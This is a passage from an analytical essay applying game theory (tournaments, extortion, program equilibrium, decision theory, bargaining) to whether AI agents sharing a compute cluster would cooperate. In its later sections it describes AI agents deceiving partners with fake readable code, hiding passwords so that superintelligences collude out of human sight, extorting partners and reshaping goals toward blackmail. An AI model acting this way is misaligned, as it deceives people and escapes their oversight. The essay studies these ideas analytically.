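Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran programs running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the runs. A more elaborate variant by Otto Borufsen, which checks every 25 rounds whether its opponent looks random or hostile, won about 31%. Axelrod ran his tournament only once, so with different random numbers Borufsen's program might well have won instead.

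The mix of competing programs also suited tit-for-tat. The programs cooperated 75% of the time on average, partly because many were designed to get along with strategies like it. When Knight and colleagues gave every move a 1% chance of being flipped, average cooperation fell to 65%, tit-for-tat lost its lead, and the new winner cooperated slightly less than average. Tit-for-tat also missed the top sixteen in an error-free tournament of 272 strategies. Most of the leaders there were programs trained for this game by machine learning, which cooperated with one another and exploited weaker entries.

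Axelrod's matches were also long. His rules gave each round a 0.346% chance of being the last, so δ was about 0.997. Glynatsi and Knight (2020), in *A meta analysis of tournaments and an evaluation of performance*, ran more than 45,000 tournaments with random selections from 195 strategies. In tournaments where the chance of each round being the last could be anything from 0 to 1, a program that always defects had the second-best median rank. Defecting strategies already dominated when that chance was 10% (δ = 0.9), even though the threshold for permanent retaliation at Axelrod's payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 is again 1/2. The threshold assumes a partner who retaliates forever, and a mixed field contains many partners who don't.

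### Cooperators among defectors

A tournament tests strategies against whichever others are submitted and doesn't show whether a strategy that few agents use at first could spread. On a large network of clusters, a successful strategy might spread because owners copy the agents that finish the most jobs.

In the table, δ = 0.8 and agents meet in pairs. Each entry is the total number of jobs, discounted as before, that the agent on the left can expect from one partnership.

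| | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always overdraws |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent plays tit-for-tat** | 10 | 4 |
| **Agent always overdraws** | 7 | 5 |

Two tit-for-tat players earn 2/(1 − 0.8) = 10 each. A defector paired with a tit-for-tat player gets three jobs on the first day and one a day afterwards, for a total of 3 + 4 = 7. Its partner gets nothing on the first day and one job a day afterwards, for a total of 4. Two defectors earn 5 each.

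With only tit-for-tat and overdrawing available, repetition turns the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt, because each strategy is the better reply to itself. If a proportion *x* of a well-mixed population plays tit-for-tat, its players average 10*x* + 4(1 − *x*) = 4 + 6*x*, and defectors average 7*x* + 5(1 − *x*) = 5 + 2*x*. Tit-for-tat does better only when *x* is above one quarter, and below that it dies out. A lone well-behaved agent among defectors therefore achieves less of its own goals by cooperating than it would by defecting, even though every partnership is long enough to support cooperation. This counts directly against the agent claim for repeated dealings.

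Clustering helps tit-for-tat a great deal. If tit-for-tat players are rare but have a proportion *p* of their dealings with their own kind, they average 4 + 6*p*, while defectors average about 5 because they meet almost only one another. Tit-for-tat therefore spreads when *p* is above one sixth, however few players use it. Longer partnerships lower both this threshold and the one without clustering, to about 1% each at δ = 0.99. A handful of cooperators with a slight preference for one another could then take over a population of defectors, so the optimists have a point about long relationships.

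The biologist Martin Nowak collected five main mechanisms by which natural selection can favour costly help. *The paradox of cooperation among selfish cancer cells* describes them: kin selection, direct reciprocity, indirect reciprocity (through reputation), network reciprocity and group selection. Each has a simple condition in terms of the cost *c* and benefit *b* of helping, which on the cluster are 1 and 2. *Evolution of Cooperation* gives the best-known condition, Hamilton's rule for kin selection, and *Dynamic utility* has payoff tables from which the conditions for indirect reciprocity and group selection can be derived.

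| Mechanism | Condition | On the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Kin selection: relatives help one another | Relatedness *r* > *c*/*b* | *r* above 1/2, which full siblings just miss |
| Direct reciprocity: the same two meet again | Chance of another round *w* > *c*/*b* | Better than an even chance |
| Indirect reciprocity: help goes to those known to help | Chance of knowing a partner's reputation *q* > *c*/*b* | Better than an even chance |
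| Network reciprocity: each deals with a few neighbours | *b*/*c* > number of neighbours *k* | Fewer than two neighbours |
| Group selection: groups compete as well as individuals | *b*/*c* > 1 + *n*/*m*, for *m* groups of at most *n* members | More groups than members in each |

The condition for direct reciprocity is the earlier threshold, because *c*/*b* equals (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*) on the cluster. The network condition is surprisingly strict. In *Direct reciprocity and model-predictive rationality explain network reciprocity over social ties*, Dercole, Della Rossa and Piccardi (2019) say that the benefit of an act must outweigh the cost of cooperating with all one's neighbours. They add that experiments with people seem to confirm this rule but not the assumption behind it, that players imitate their more successful neighbours. The conditions may carry over to AI agents just as unevenly,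 since each depends on how strategies spread, which nobody has settled for deployed agents.

### Cooperation that does not last

Once tit-for-tat has taken over, it is less secure than the table suggests. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if a few agents playing another strategy can't displace it. For every possible newcomer, the resident strategy must either do better against itself than the newcomer does against it, or do equally well against itself and better against the newcomer than the newcomer does against itself. Axelrod had argued that reciprocal strategies are stable in roughly this sense. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) showed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game* that no strategy without a random element is evolutionarily stable.

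The trouble comes from newcomers that behave like the residents until something unusual happens. In a population of tit-for-tat players, an agent that always cooperates also scores 10, so such agents can become common by chance. A defector can then spread, because it earns 3/(1 − 0.8) = 15 from each of them.

A newcomer that retaliates only after two overdrafts in a row can do better than tit-for-tat. This happens as long as there are a few agents that overdraw on their first day and play tit-for-tat afterwards. An ordinary tit-for-tat player and one of these agents take turns overdrawing, and the tit-for-tat player earns about 6.7. The more patient newcomer lets the first overdraft pass and earns 8.

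Constant defection isn't evolutionarily stable by this standard either. Among defectors, the suspicious openers behave like everyone else, so they too can become common by chance. Boyd and Lorberbaum's result gives reason to doubt that a population will settle permanently on either cooperation or defection.

A later paper, *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game*, showed that the result depends on flawless play. If agents always have some chance of making a mistake, every sequence of moves eventually occurs, which exposes any difference between strategies. A strategy can then be stable if it is the best reply to itself after every possible history. Constant defection meets this condition, but tit-for-tat doesn't, because after one accidental overdraft the injured player earns about 8.3 by retaliating and starting a feud, but 10 by ignoring the overdraft.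 Cooperative strategies can also meet it if they handle accidents better, for instance by accepting one round of retaliation for their own mistakes without hitting back. Mistakes therefore make stability possible again for both cooperation and defection, without favoring either.

### Extortion

All the strategies so far either share the gains from cooperation fairly evenly or destroy them. In 2012 a physicist and a computational biologist surprised the field with a strategy that does neither. Press and Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found that one player can force a fixed relation between the two players' long-run average scores, whatever the other player does. An extortion strategy uses this to take a multiple of the partner's gain over mutual defection:

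*s*ₓ − *P* = χ(*s*ᵧ − *P*),

where *s*ₓ is the extortioner's average, *s*ᵧ is the partner's, and χ (chi) is the extortion factor.

With the cluster's payoffs and χ = 3, the drug agent could choose its probability of holding back each day based on what both agents did the day before. The probability would be 0.8 if both held back, 0.3 if only the drug agent held back, 0.5 if only the fund agent held back, and 0 if both overdrew.

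The fund agent does best against this rule by holding back every day. The drug agent then overdraws on two days out of seven in the long run. It averages (5 × 2 + 2 × 3)/7, or about 2.29 jobs a day, and the fund agent averages 10/7, or about 1.43. The drug agent's gain over one job a day is three times the fund agent's, as the formula requires. With Axelrod's payoffs, the same factor gives averages of 3.73 for the drug agent and 1.91 for the fund agent.

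The fund agent has a reason to give in, since overdrawing more often would hurt it as well as the drug agent. Press and Dyson simulated partners that improved their own score in small steps, and in every case they tried, the partner ended up giving the extortioner its maximum score. A partner that recognizes the extortion can instead treat the rule as an ultimatum and refuse, accepting a lower score in the hope that the extortioner will settle for less. This won't work if the extortioner has fixed its rule and stopped paying attention.

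This agent defects regularly in an endless relationship and achieves its own goals better than it would under mutual cooperation. Patience doesn't help the victim. The claim about agents holds only under a further condition, such as having partners who are willing to accept a loss to punish unfairness.

Defenders of cooperation can reasonably reply that extortioners do badly against each other. If both demand three times the other's gain, both demands can be met only if each scores one job. As extortioners become more common in a population, they meet each other more often and lose their advantage. Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, report that extortion fails in all but very small evolving populations. A family of "generous" strategies from the same mathematical class spreads instead. A generous player cooperates fully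 with other cooperators, and when a partner departs from mutual cooperation, it accepts a larger loss than the partner suffers.

The generosity has a limit. In a population of *N* players, the partner's loss must be at least (*N* + 1)/(2*N* − 1) of the generous player's own, which is about 51% when *N* is 100. A strategy that meets this condition is robust, meaning that natural selection will not favour its replacement by any single mutant. In simulations that allowed every strategy with a memory of one round, populations spent more than a hundred times as long near these strategies as chance would predict, again except in very small populations.

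The reply holds for a single population whose members meet and copy one another. *The Evolution of Extortion in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (2012) agrees that extortion can't be the final outcome of evolution in such a population, and adds that it can help cooperation get started. But the paper describes an exception when two separate populations interact. A host species can use extortion to enslave the organisms living inside it, because hosts don't have to play against other hosts. A large company whose agents bargain mostly with customers' agents, and rarely with one another, would be in a similar position.

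People don't always hold out against extortion either. In the laboratory experiments of *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, people played against computer programs. Extortion earned more than generosity when the games were long and the players knew they faced a computer. More than half of the extortionate programs averaged more than they would have earned from mutual cooperation. Perhaps people see less point in punishing a machine to change its behavior, although they might think differently if the machine could learn.

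### Agents that can be copied, renamed or retrained

Repetition makes defection unprofitable only if the agents recognise each other, care enough about later rounds, notice defections soon enough, retaliate against them, and don't know which round is the last. People in a village meet most of these conditions without trying. AI agents may meet some of them better than people do, but recognition is the most doubtful.

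Patience is probably the smallest problem. An agent can care about what happens after its own shutdown, because its goal may extend past that point. If the drug agent wants as many drugs screened as possible, and another agent will take over its work on Friday, it has a reason to leave its successor a cooperative partner. If its goal is only to finish this week's batch, Friday is a known last round. Whoever writes the goal therefore has some control over δ, though many tasks people give agents today have a deadline.

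How easily an agent can detect defection depends on the setting. A cluster keeps logs, so the fund agent can learn about an overdraft within minutes. If the two agents exchanged research results instead, defection would be harder to detect, because the drug agent could hold back its best results without leaving a trace.

**Renaming** does more damage, because an agent that can open a new account after every overdraft leaves its bad record behind. Free renaming reduces *q*, the chance that a defection has consequences, to zero. The condition *q* ≥ (1 − δ)/δ then fails however patient the agent is, because the right-hand side is above zero for every δ below 1. The usual remedy is to charge for new names. On the cluster, a non-refundable fee worth more than one job would be enough, since overdrawing under a fresh name gains one job a day, but honest newcomers would have to pay it too. Alternatively,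 partners can treat every stranger as a likely defector, which wastes the first days of every honest partnership.

When an agent can be copied, its partners have to decide whom to punish. Suppose the drug company runs ten copies of its agent on ten clusters, and all ten partners retaliate if any copy overdraws. This strongly deters a copy from overdrawing alone, because it would risk ten partnerships for one extra job. But it doesn't deter the company any more than before, because the company can have all ten copies overdraw on the same day. The gain and the loss are then both ten times as large, so the threshold is still 1/2.

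Copies can also help one another at the expense of everyone else. Glynatsi and Knight describe the tournament held in 2004 for the twentieth anniversary of Axelrod's, where a team from Southampton University submitted 60 programs that could recognise each other. They colluded to raise the scores of a chosen few, and three of them took the top places. There was plenty of cooperation within the team, but it was collusion, and it beat the reciprocators. (Whether copies have a reason to cooperate simply because they reason alike is a separate question, which doesn't depend on repetition.)

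Retraining breaks the link between an agent's record and what it will do next. After a hundred quiet days, the fund agent has good evidence about the drug agent's strategy, but an overnight update can make all of it useless while the drug agent keeps its name. For the fund agent, this is hardly different from meeting a new partner. This may matter a lot in practice, because Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation language models developed through repetition deteriorated drastically when their partners varied. Retraining can also turn an agent into the kind of partner that Press and Dyson's extortioner can exploit, if the training rewards only the agent's own score and the other side's strategy is fixed.

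Owners meet these conditions better than their agents do. A drug company has a legal name, expects to be in business next year, and remembers who cheated it. If the cluster's operator records overdrafts against the company and cuts its quota no matter which copy or version of the agent was responsible, then renaming, copying or retraining the agent no longer avoids the penalty. Most of Hobbes's argument then applies again, with the company as the party that needs allies. But it gives the agent a reason to cooperate only to the extent that the agent's goal depends on how the company fares. An agent whose goal is to screen drugs on this cluster has a reason to protect the quota, but one whose goal has drifted to something the company never asked for may have none.

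## Must agents that can read or resemble each other cooperate?

Retaliation works only if agents meet again, and the drug company's agent and the hedge fund's agent might share a cluster for only a day. Unlike human strangers, software agents could show each other their source code or learn that they run on the same model. Some philosophers and computer scientists think that either would make cooperation rational even in a single meeting. If so, the agent claim could be true of software that meets only once, the case where the payoff table seems to refute it.

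### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

David Gauthier developed the idea for people in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), as a reply to Hobbes's Foole. A straight maximiser always takes the action that best serves its goals at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps its side of a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement as long as it expects the other side to do the same, even when cheating would serve its goals better. With everyone else it behaves like a straight maximiser.

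The difference matters most when one party acts after the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Hume's example of two farmers whose corn ripens on successive days. Both would gain by helping each other, but the farmer who gets help today has nothing to gain by returning it tomorrow. The neighbour foresees this and doesn't help, and both lose their harvests. A constrained maximiser would return the help, so a neighbour who could see this disposition in advance would help first.

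Gauthier called people "translucent", meaning that others can't see their dispositions perfectly but have a fair chance of telling which type they are. We can calculate how good that chance must be.

Suppose that a share *x* of the agents are constrained, and that agents meet in random pairs on the cluster. When two constrained agents meet, they recognise each other and hold back with probability *m*. When a constrained agent meets a straight one, it takes the other for one of its own kind and holds back alone with probability *e*. In all other cases both overdraw and finish one job each. Mutual recognition gains a constrained agent one job and exploitation costs it one, so it averages

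1 + *xm* − (1 − *x*)*e*.

A straight agent gains two extra jobs whenever it fools a constrained one, so it averages

1 + 2*xe*.

The constrained agent does better when *xm* − (1 − *x*)*e* > 2*xe*. Dividing by *xe* and rearranging gives

*m*/*e* > 2 + (1 − *x*)/*x* = 1 + 1/*x*.

If half the population is constrained, constrained agents do better than straight ones only when true recognition (*m*) is more than three times as likely as exploitation (*e*). With *m* at 80% and *e* at 20%, constrained agents average 1.3 jobs and straight ones 1.2. If *e* rises to 30%, constrained agents average 1.25 and straight ones 1.3. The ratio of *m* to *e* must exceed 11 if only a tenth of the population is constrained, and it must exceed 2 however many agents are constrained.

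In *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, Franssen (1994) argues that Gauthier's reasoning may apply only to a single rational agent that joins a population of simple rule-followers. The inequality does treat *x* as given. If everyone is choosing a disposition at once, *x* depends on what they choose, and in a population of straight maximisers nobody has a reason to change first.

An old worry is whether a constrained maximiser really chooses to cooperate. If it can reconsider when it is time to act, it will see that cheating pays, and if it can't, a mechanism is producing its behaviour and the agent isn't deciding anything. This matters less for software, because the drug company chooses a program beforehand and the program then runs. The philosopher Peter Danielson took this view and built constrained maximisers as programs that could read and execute one another.

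### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz gave the approach its standard form, program equilibrium, in 2004. Each owner submits a program, and each program receives the text of the other before it acts. Suppose that both owners submit this one:

> Compare the other program's text with this one. If they are identical, keep to the share. Otherwise, overdraw.

The texts match, so both agents hold back and finish two jobs. If the drug company submitted a different program, the texts would no longer match, the fund's program would overdraw, and the drug company would finish at most one job. The same is true for the fund. Neither owner gains by changing its program alone, so the pair is a Nash equilibrium in a game with one round and no outside enforcement. The payoffs on the cluster have not changed, but the owners are now choosing programs, and each program can respond to the other.

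The comparison is very brittle. A program with one extra space would get the same treatment as a program that always overdraws, and two companies that had never spoken would be unlikely to write identical text.

Later versions check what the other program does. In 2014 Barasz, Christiano and colleagues studied programs that hold back if they can prove that the other program will hold back against them. Two such programs both hold back, rather than waiting for each other forever, because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that if a formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can prove *P*. Let *P* be the statement that both programs hold back. If *P* had a proof, each program would find it and hold back, so *P* would be true. The system can prove this too, so by Löb's theorem it can prove *P*, and both programs hold back even if their texts differ. Andrew Critch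 later extended the result to programs that can search for proofs only up to a limit, provided the limit is high enough.

Caspar Oesterheld proposed a simpler method in 2019. With a small probability, say 5%, the program holds back without running a simulation. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies that program's choice. When two such programs meet, each simulation starts another until one holds back without simulating, which takes about 20 steps on average. Each earlier simulation then copies that decision, so both programs hold back. A program that always overdraws would exploit this one 5% of the time and average 1.1 jobs, compared with the two it could have had by holding back.

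Danielson had run into the problem that this small probability solves. If one program copies its opponent's move and the other does the opposite, they can loop forever and never move. He still built an approximate constrained maximiser that cooperates with copies of itself. A second program did better by cooperating only with agents whose cooperation depended on its own, and it took three jobs from anything that cooperated unconditionally. Readable code therefore gives an agent no reason to cooperate unconditionally, and an agent that visibly does so invites exploitation.

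### Copies and superrationality

Two agents that run on the same model may not need to read each other to cooperate. In *Metamagical Themas* (1985), Douglas Hofstadter argued that equally rational thinkers who face the same problem will reach the same answer, and should choose with that in mind. He called this superrationality. If both agents will do the same thing, the only possible cells of the table are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better because it yields two jobs rather than one.

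The resemblance need not be perfect. If the other agent makes the same choice with probability *s*, holding back yields 2*s* jobs on average and overdrawing yields *s* + 3(1 − *s*) = 3 − 2*s*, so holding back is better when *s* is above three quarters.

This calculation follows *evidential* decision theory, in which an agent judges each choice by what it should expect to happen given that it makes that choice. *Causal* decision theory counts only what the choice causes. The drug agent's choice has no effect on the fund agent's, even if they are perfect copies, so for a causal reasoner the table is unchanged and it overdraws.

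The philosopher David Lewis pointed out that this is the same dispute as the one over Newcomb's problem. A transparent box holds a thousand dollars, and an opaque box holds either a million or nothing. A reliable predictor has put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the player to take only that box. The cluster has exactly this structure. Each agent can always take one extra job for itself, and it gets two more if the other agent has held back. The other agent's choice corresponds to the prediction. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for half a century without settling it, so we cannot yet conclude that every rational agent must accept an argument for cooperation that depends on the evidential answer.

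Evidential reasoning also fails to help Hume's farmers. Once the second farmer has seen the first one's choice, his own choice gives no further evidence about it, so he does not return the help. Yudkowsky and Soares's *functional* decision theory can handle some of these cases. Under it, an agent chooses as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure appears, including in a copy of the agent or in the mind of someone predicting it.

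Nate Soares, one of the theory's inventors, thinks some readers have misunderstood it in concluding that agents who follow it would be friendly to one another, or even to humanity. The agent cooperates with its copy because the copy's choice depends on its own, so cooperating gets it more of what it wants. It defects against a rock with the word "cooperate" painted on it, since the rock will do the same thing regardless, though it might cooperate if it expected mostly to meet agents that judge it by how it treats rocks. Similarly, if someone has filled the opaque box without making any prediction, the agent takes both boxes.

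This seems right, and it severely limits the argument from copies. The argument gives an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips a reason to cooperate with another AI that can predict it, but not with people who can't.

### What language models do with a similarity score

Real agents are rarely perfect copies. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2023), Oesterheld and colleagues note that full transparency is often unrealistic, while partial transparency is common. They show that when agents see only a signal of how much their policies differ, there can be an equilibrium in which they cooperate with agents whose policies are similar to their own.

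Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, gave nine language models such a signal in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma. They told each model how similar it was to the other player, from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. Without a score, every model except GPT-4o, an older model, defected nearly every time. With a score, six models always defected at 0% and always cooperated at 100%, reaching full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80%, but never at 100%.

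The models' written reasoning suggests that most of this was self-interest. Another language model, which classified the reasoning, found the agent's own payoff to be an important consideration throughout, while appeals to joint welfare were mostly absent. Superrational arguments became more common as the score rose, and appeared in up to 96% of the reasoning. GPT-5.4 mini tended to argue like a causal decision theorist. (Kundu and colleagues also cite an Anthropic evaluation in which more capable models had attitudes more favourable to evidential reasoning.)

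In their simple model of this behaviour, *b* is the probability that the other player will switch strategies if the agent does, and otherwise stay put. If both agents on the cluster are overdrawing, an agent that switches to holding back gets an average of 2*b* jobs instead of one, so switching is better when *b* is above one half. This agrees with the earlier threshold of three quarters, because an agent that copies half the time and otherwise tosses a coin will match 75% of the time. With more players, all of them have to switch together. If *b* is 0.9 and the players switch independently, the probability that nine others all switch is only about 39%. The language models also had much more difficulty cooperating in a game with more than two players.

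The weak point is the source of the score. Kundu and colleagues told the models that it came from one of ten tests, two of which were random die rolls and coin tosses. Of the five models in this experiment, only DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 identified agreement on random sequences as meaningless, and even they cooperated about 25% and 67% of the time, respectively, when the score was 100%.

The models also overrated their resemblance to one another. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of difficult academic questions, their answers differed so much that scores based on agreement led to almost universal defection. The average payoff was 1.02, where 1 is mutual defection and 2 is mutual cooperation. When the models judged their similarity themselves, from the other model's answers and explanations, the average rose to 1.62. The added cooperation is welcome, but much of it apparently rested on a mistake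 that an agent who understood it could exploit. Tewolde writes in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* that cooperation from similarity can be "poorly grounded".

Resemblance may affect cooperation even when nobody mentions it. *Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* reports that, among 276 pairs of language models in eight games, pairs with more similar internal representations cooperated more and produced work that was less novel. Differences in performance did not explain the effect. But shared habits could produce it as easily as superrational reasoning could, and an agent that cooperates out of habit might not cooperate if it stops to calculate its best move.

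### Changing goals and merging them

A constrained maximiser keeps its goals but limits how it pursues them. Koons (1994) notes in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice* that an agent could get nearly the same effect by changing its utility function so that deliberately breaking the rules became the worst outcome. People can't change their utility functions at will, but software agents might be able to.

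*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) describes when an AI would want to change its own goals. In its example, an AI promises Alice a reward if she is nice to it. Once she has been nice, the AI would only lose by rewarding her, so Alice doesn't believe the promise and is mean. The AI would do better if Alice could see that it had given itself a strong dislike of breaking its word. The paper lists three conditions for such a change: the AI expects to do better by its old goals, it cares how others will treat it, and others can at least partly observe its goals.

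On the cluster, this works if the fund agent moves first and can see that the drug agent now hates to cheat a partner who has held back. If they move at the same time, both agents would have to change, because overdrawing would still be dominant for the fund agent if only the drug agent changed.

According to Miller and colleagues, how much an AI would change its goals depends on how powerful the others around it are. An AI far stronger than everything around it has no need to change, while one with a few powerful neighbours would probably change somewhat. If many equally powerful AIs were struggling to survive, they would give up nearly all of their original goals and converge on almost the same utility function, the one best suited to influencing other AIs. Miller and colleagues regard this convergence as a counterexample to the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which is meant to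 hold in every environment.

The last scenario is less cooperative than it may sound. An agent can also make its *threats* credible by making itself want revenge, so the goals that survive might be ones that make an agent good at blackmail. It is also unclear whose interests the process serves. Each change is an improvement by the agent's goals at that moment, but earlier changes shaped those goals. An agent that at first wanted only to screen drugs could approve every change and end up with hardly any interest in drugs.

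The computer engineer Wei Dai has suggested that AIs could go further and merge. Two agents with utility functions *U*₁ and *U*₂ would replace themselves with a single agent that maximises *wU*₁ + (1 − *w*)*U*₂, where *w* is an agreed weight. If each function counts finished jobs and *w* is one half, the merged agent maximises the total number of finished jobs. It therefore keeps to both shares, and there is no longer a second agent for it to cheat.

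Dai argues more generally that designers will be able to search a much larger space of minds than evolution did, and that some of these minds will coordinate far better than people do. Since coordination is a competitive advantage, designers will look for such minds. One critic answered that the same incentive applied to genes, and that whatever can enjoy the benefits of cooperation without contributing will tend to spread. Dai replied that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to ensure it is mutual. That is a fair reply, but it makes his argument depend on the mechanism.

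### Fakes and unreadable code

Every mechanism so far depends on agents acting on what they show. The drug company could send the fund a friendly program and run a different one. Such deception raises *e* in Gauthier's inequality. If a straight maximiser can always pass for a constrained one, *e* is as high as *m*. The ratio then falls to 1, and an agent cannot gain by constraining itself, however many others do so.

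Soares argues that a powerful AI bargaining with humans has some incentive to make its mind readable, so that they can see it would keep the bargain. But it has a stronger incentive to look readable and then break the bargain, because it would get everything. It might even hide a password in its code that other superintelligences would find but humans would not, and cooperate only with those who found it. Soares adds that anyone who could examine a mind well enough to trust such a deal could probably have built an AI with good goals in the first place.

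Even honestly disclosed code can be unreadable. No general method can predict what an arbitrary program will do, and these agents are neural networks with billions of learned numbers. With an exact copy of those numbers, the fund can test the drug agent in as many situations as it likes, but it may still miss the one that matters.

The most practical answer is probably to avoid the need for agents to read each other's minds. The drug agent could hand this one decision to a ten-line program that the fund agent can read in full. Two AIs that wanted to merge could build the successor together, each checking the other's work, and then transfer their machines to it. But someone has to guarantee that the short program really controls the quota, or that neither AI has kept some machines back. On a shared cluster, the operator could do this. The agents would then be cooperating under an arrangement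 enforced by a third party, as Kant's devils do, whereas the argument was supposed to show that software could cooperate without a third party.

### Whose terms, and who commits first

Even if every agent can read every other perfectly, cooperation is only one possible outcome. Two programs that always overdraw are also in equilibrium with each other. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem, so unequal bargains can be equilibria too. For example, the drug company's program could overdraw a third of the time while the fund's always holds back, with each program doing its part only if the other's text is exactly as expected.

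Gauthier hoped that fairness would settle the terms. In his view, a rational agent refuses any arrangement that gives it less than a fair share, which leaves greedy agents without partners. Koons reports Jody Kraus and Jules Coleman's objection that agents who accept unfair terms can deal with everyone, including the greedy, and benefit when stricter agents take losses to deter greed. In one of Koons's examples, the choice between being strict and being lenient is itself a Prisoner's Dilemma, with the same payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as the cluster.

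Koons fixes this by having strict agents also refuse to deal with lenient agents, with anyone who deals with lenient agents, and so on indefinitely. Once enough agents adopt the rule, they all have a reason to keep it. But there are infinitely many conceptions of a fair share, and each has its own version of the rule, so two groups of fair-minded agents with slightly different ideas of fairness would refuse to deal with each other.

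Agents that foresee this have a reason to set the terms early. Suppose the drug agent binds itself to overdraw a third of the time if the fund agent accepts those terms, and always if it doesn't. A fund agent that reads this before choosing does best to accept, because it then averages 1⅓ jobs instead of one. The fund agent could have made the same demand first. Daniel Kokotajlo named this the commitment races problem in 2019. Each agent gains by committing first, possibly before it has thought the matter through, and may prefer not to learn what the other has already committed to. If both bind themselves to demanding the larger share before either reads the other's code, both overdraw and finish one job each.

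## Would capable agents always avoid costly conflict?

An optimist would call such clashes over the larger share a mistake that capable agents will learn to avoid. Fighting uses up things that both sides want. Whatever division they expect a fight to produce, they could agree on a similar one beforehand and keep what the fight would have destroyed. This argument seems to apply whatever the agents' goals are, because it assumes only that each side loses something it values by fighting.

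Suppose the cluster's operator adds 100 machines and leaves the drug agent and the fund agent to settle who gets them. If they can't agree, they will sabotage each other's jobs until one gives up and the other takes all 100 machines. The drug agent has a 60% chance of winning, and each agent would lose the equivalent of 10 machines by fighting. The drug agent expects 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 machines from fighting, and the fund agent expects 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Any split that gives the drug agent between 50 and 70 machines is better for both than fighting.

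Fearon (1995) showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* that whenever fighting is costly, there are peaceful divisions of the prize that two states would both prefer to war. Let the prize be worth 1, *p* be the chance that side A wins, and *c*ₐ and *c*ᵦ be the two sides' costs of fighting. Side A prefers a share *x* to fighting if *x* > *p* − *c*ₐ, and side B prefers the remainder if *x* < *p* + *c*ᵦ. The bargaining range between these limits is *c*ₐ + *c*ᵦ wide.

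This undermines the familiar explanations that states fight because each expects to gain more than it loses, or because no higher authority stops them. Both agents on the cluster expect to gain from fighting (50 machines and 30) and nobody stops them, but they would still do better to settle. Fearon argues that an explanation has to show what keeps the two sides from finding or keeping a deal. His three candidates are private information, an inability to make binding commitments, and stakes that can't be divided.

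### Strength that the other side can't see

Suppose the fund agent doesn't know how strong the drug agent is. The drug agent may be weak, with a 60% chance of winning a fight as before, or strong, with a 90% chance because it has found a security flaw in the fund agent's software. A weak drug agent will settle for 50 machines, but a strong one won't accept fewer than 80, since it expects 0.9 × 100 − 10 = 80 from a fight. The fund agent can make one final offer.

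If the fund agent offers 80, the drug agent accepts whether it is weak or strong, and the fund agent keeps 20. If the fund agent offers 50, a weak drug agent accepts and the fund agent keeps 50. A strong one fights, and the fund agent's expected payoff is 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0. If *w* is the probability that the drug agent is weak, the low offer is worth 50*w* on average, which is more than 20 whenever *w* is above 40%. A fund agent that thinks weakness and strength equally likely will therefore make the low offer, and a fight will follow half the time even though the fund agent reasoned correctly.

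The drug agent could announce that it is strong, but a weak agent would say the same thing to get 30 more machines, so the fund agent would learn nothing from the announcement. Fearon gives an example from July 1914, when Russia's foreign minister warned Germany that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. German leaders gave the warning little weight because they expected Russia to say this whether or not it meant to fight. The German secretary of state wrote, "There is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." A signal is informative only if a weaker or less determined state would not want to send it. Mobilising an army can meet this condition, but it does so by creating a real risk of war.

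A better procedure can prevent a fight in some cases. Suppose a mediator makes a final offer of 80 machines for the drug agent and 20 for the fund agent. The fund agent would expect 30 from fighting a weak rival and nothing from fighting a strong one, or 30*w* on average, so it prefers the offer as long as *w* is below two thirds. Above two thirds, no procedure can guarantee peace unless the drug agent can prove its strength. If a procedure never led to a fight, a weak drug agent could get the strong one's deal by acting strong. A strong one won't accept less than 80, so the fund agent would get at most 20 from either type and would rather fight.

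The best-known result of this kind is a theorem that Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983. It concerns a seller and a buyer who each privately know what an item is worth to them. The two values are independent and spread over overlapping ranges, so neither side can be sure beforehand that the buyer values the item more. Suppose also that each must expect to gain by taking part, each may misreport its value, and no outsider puts in money. Then no bargaining procedure can ensure that they trade if and only if the buyer values the item more. Because the theorem covers every possible procedure, cleverer bargainers can't escape it by inventing a better one.

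The theorem is about trade and doesn't apply to every conflict. In the cluster case, both sides know that some peaceful split is better than fighting, so the mediator can sometimes succeed. The theorem also assumes that neither side can prove what it knows, but software might be able to.

Sometimes two sides disagree about who would win. If each thinks it has a 90% chance, each demands at least 80 machines, and no split satisfies both. The same is true in the cluster example whenever the two estimates add up to more than 120%. Fearon holds that fully rational parties with the same information would reach the same estimate, so he traces such disagreements to private information as well. Agents with the same information could still disagree because the world is complicated, but he counts that as a limit on their rationality. Greater intelligence should help with this last kind of disagreement.

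### Deals that one side will want to break

Two agents that know everything about each other can still fight if one of them can't be trusted to keep a deal. Suppose the 100 machines are available for four months, and whoever wins a fight keeps them for the rest of that time. The drug agent has a 60% chance of winning now and will have a 90% chance after an upgrade next month.

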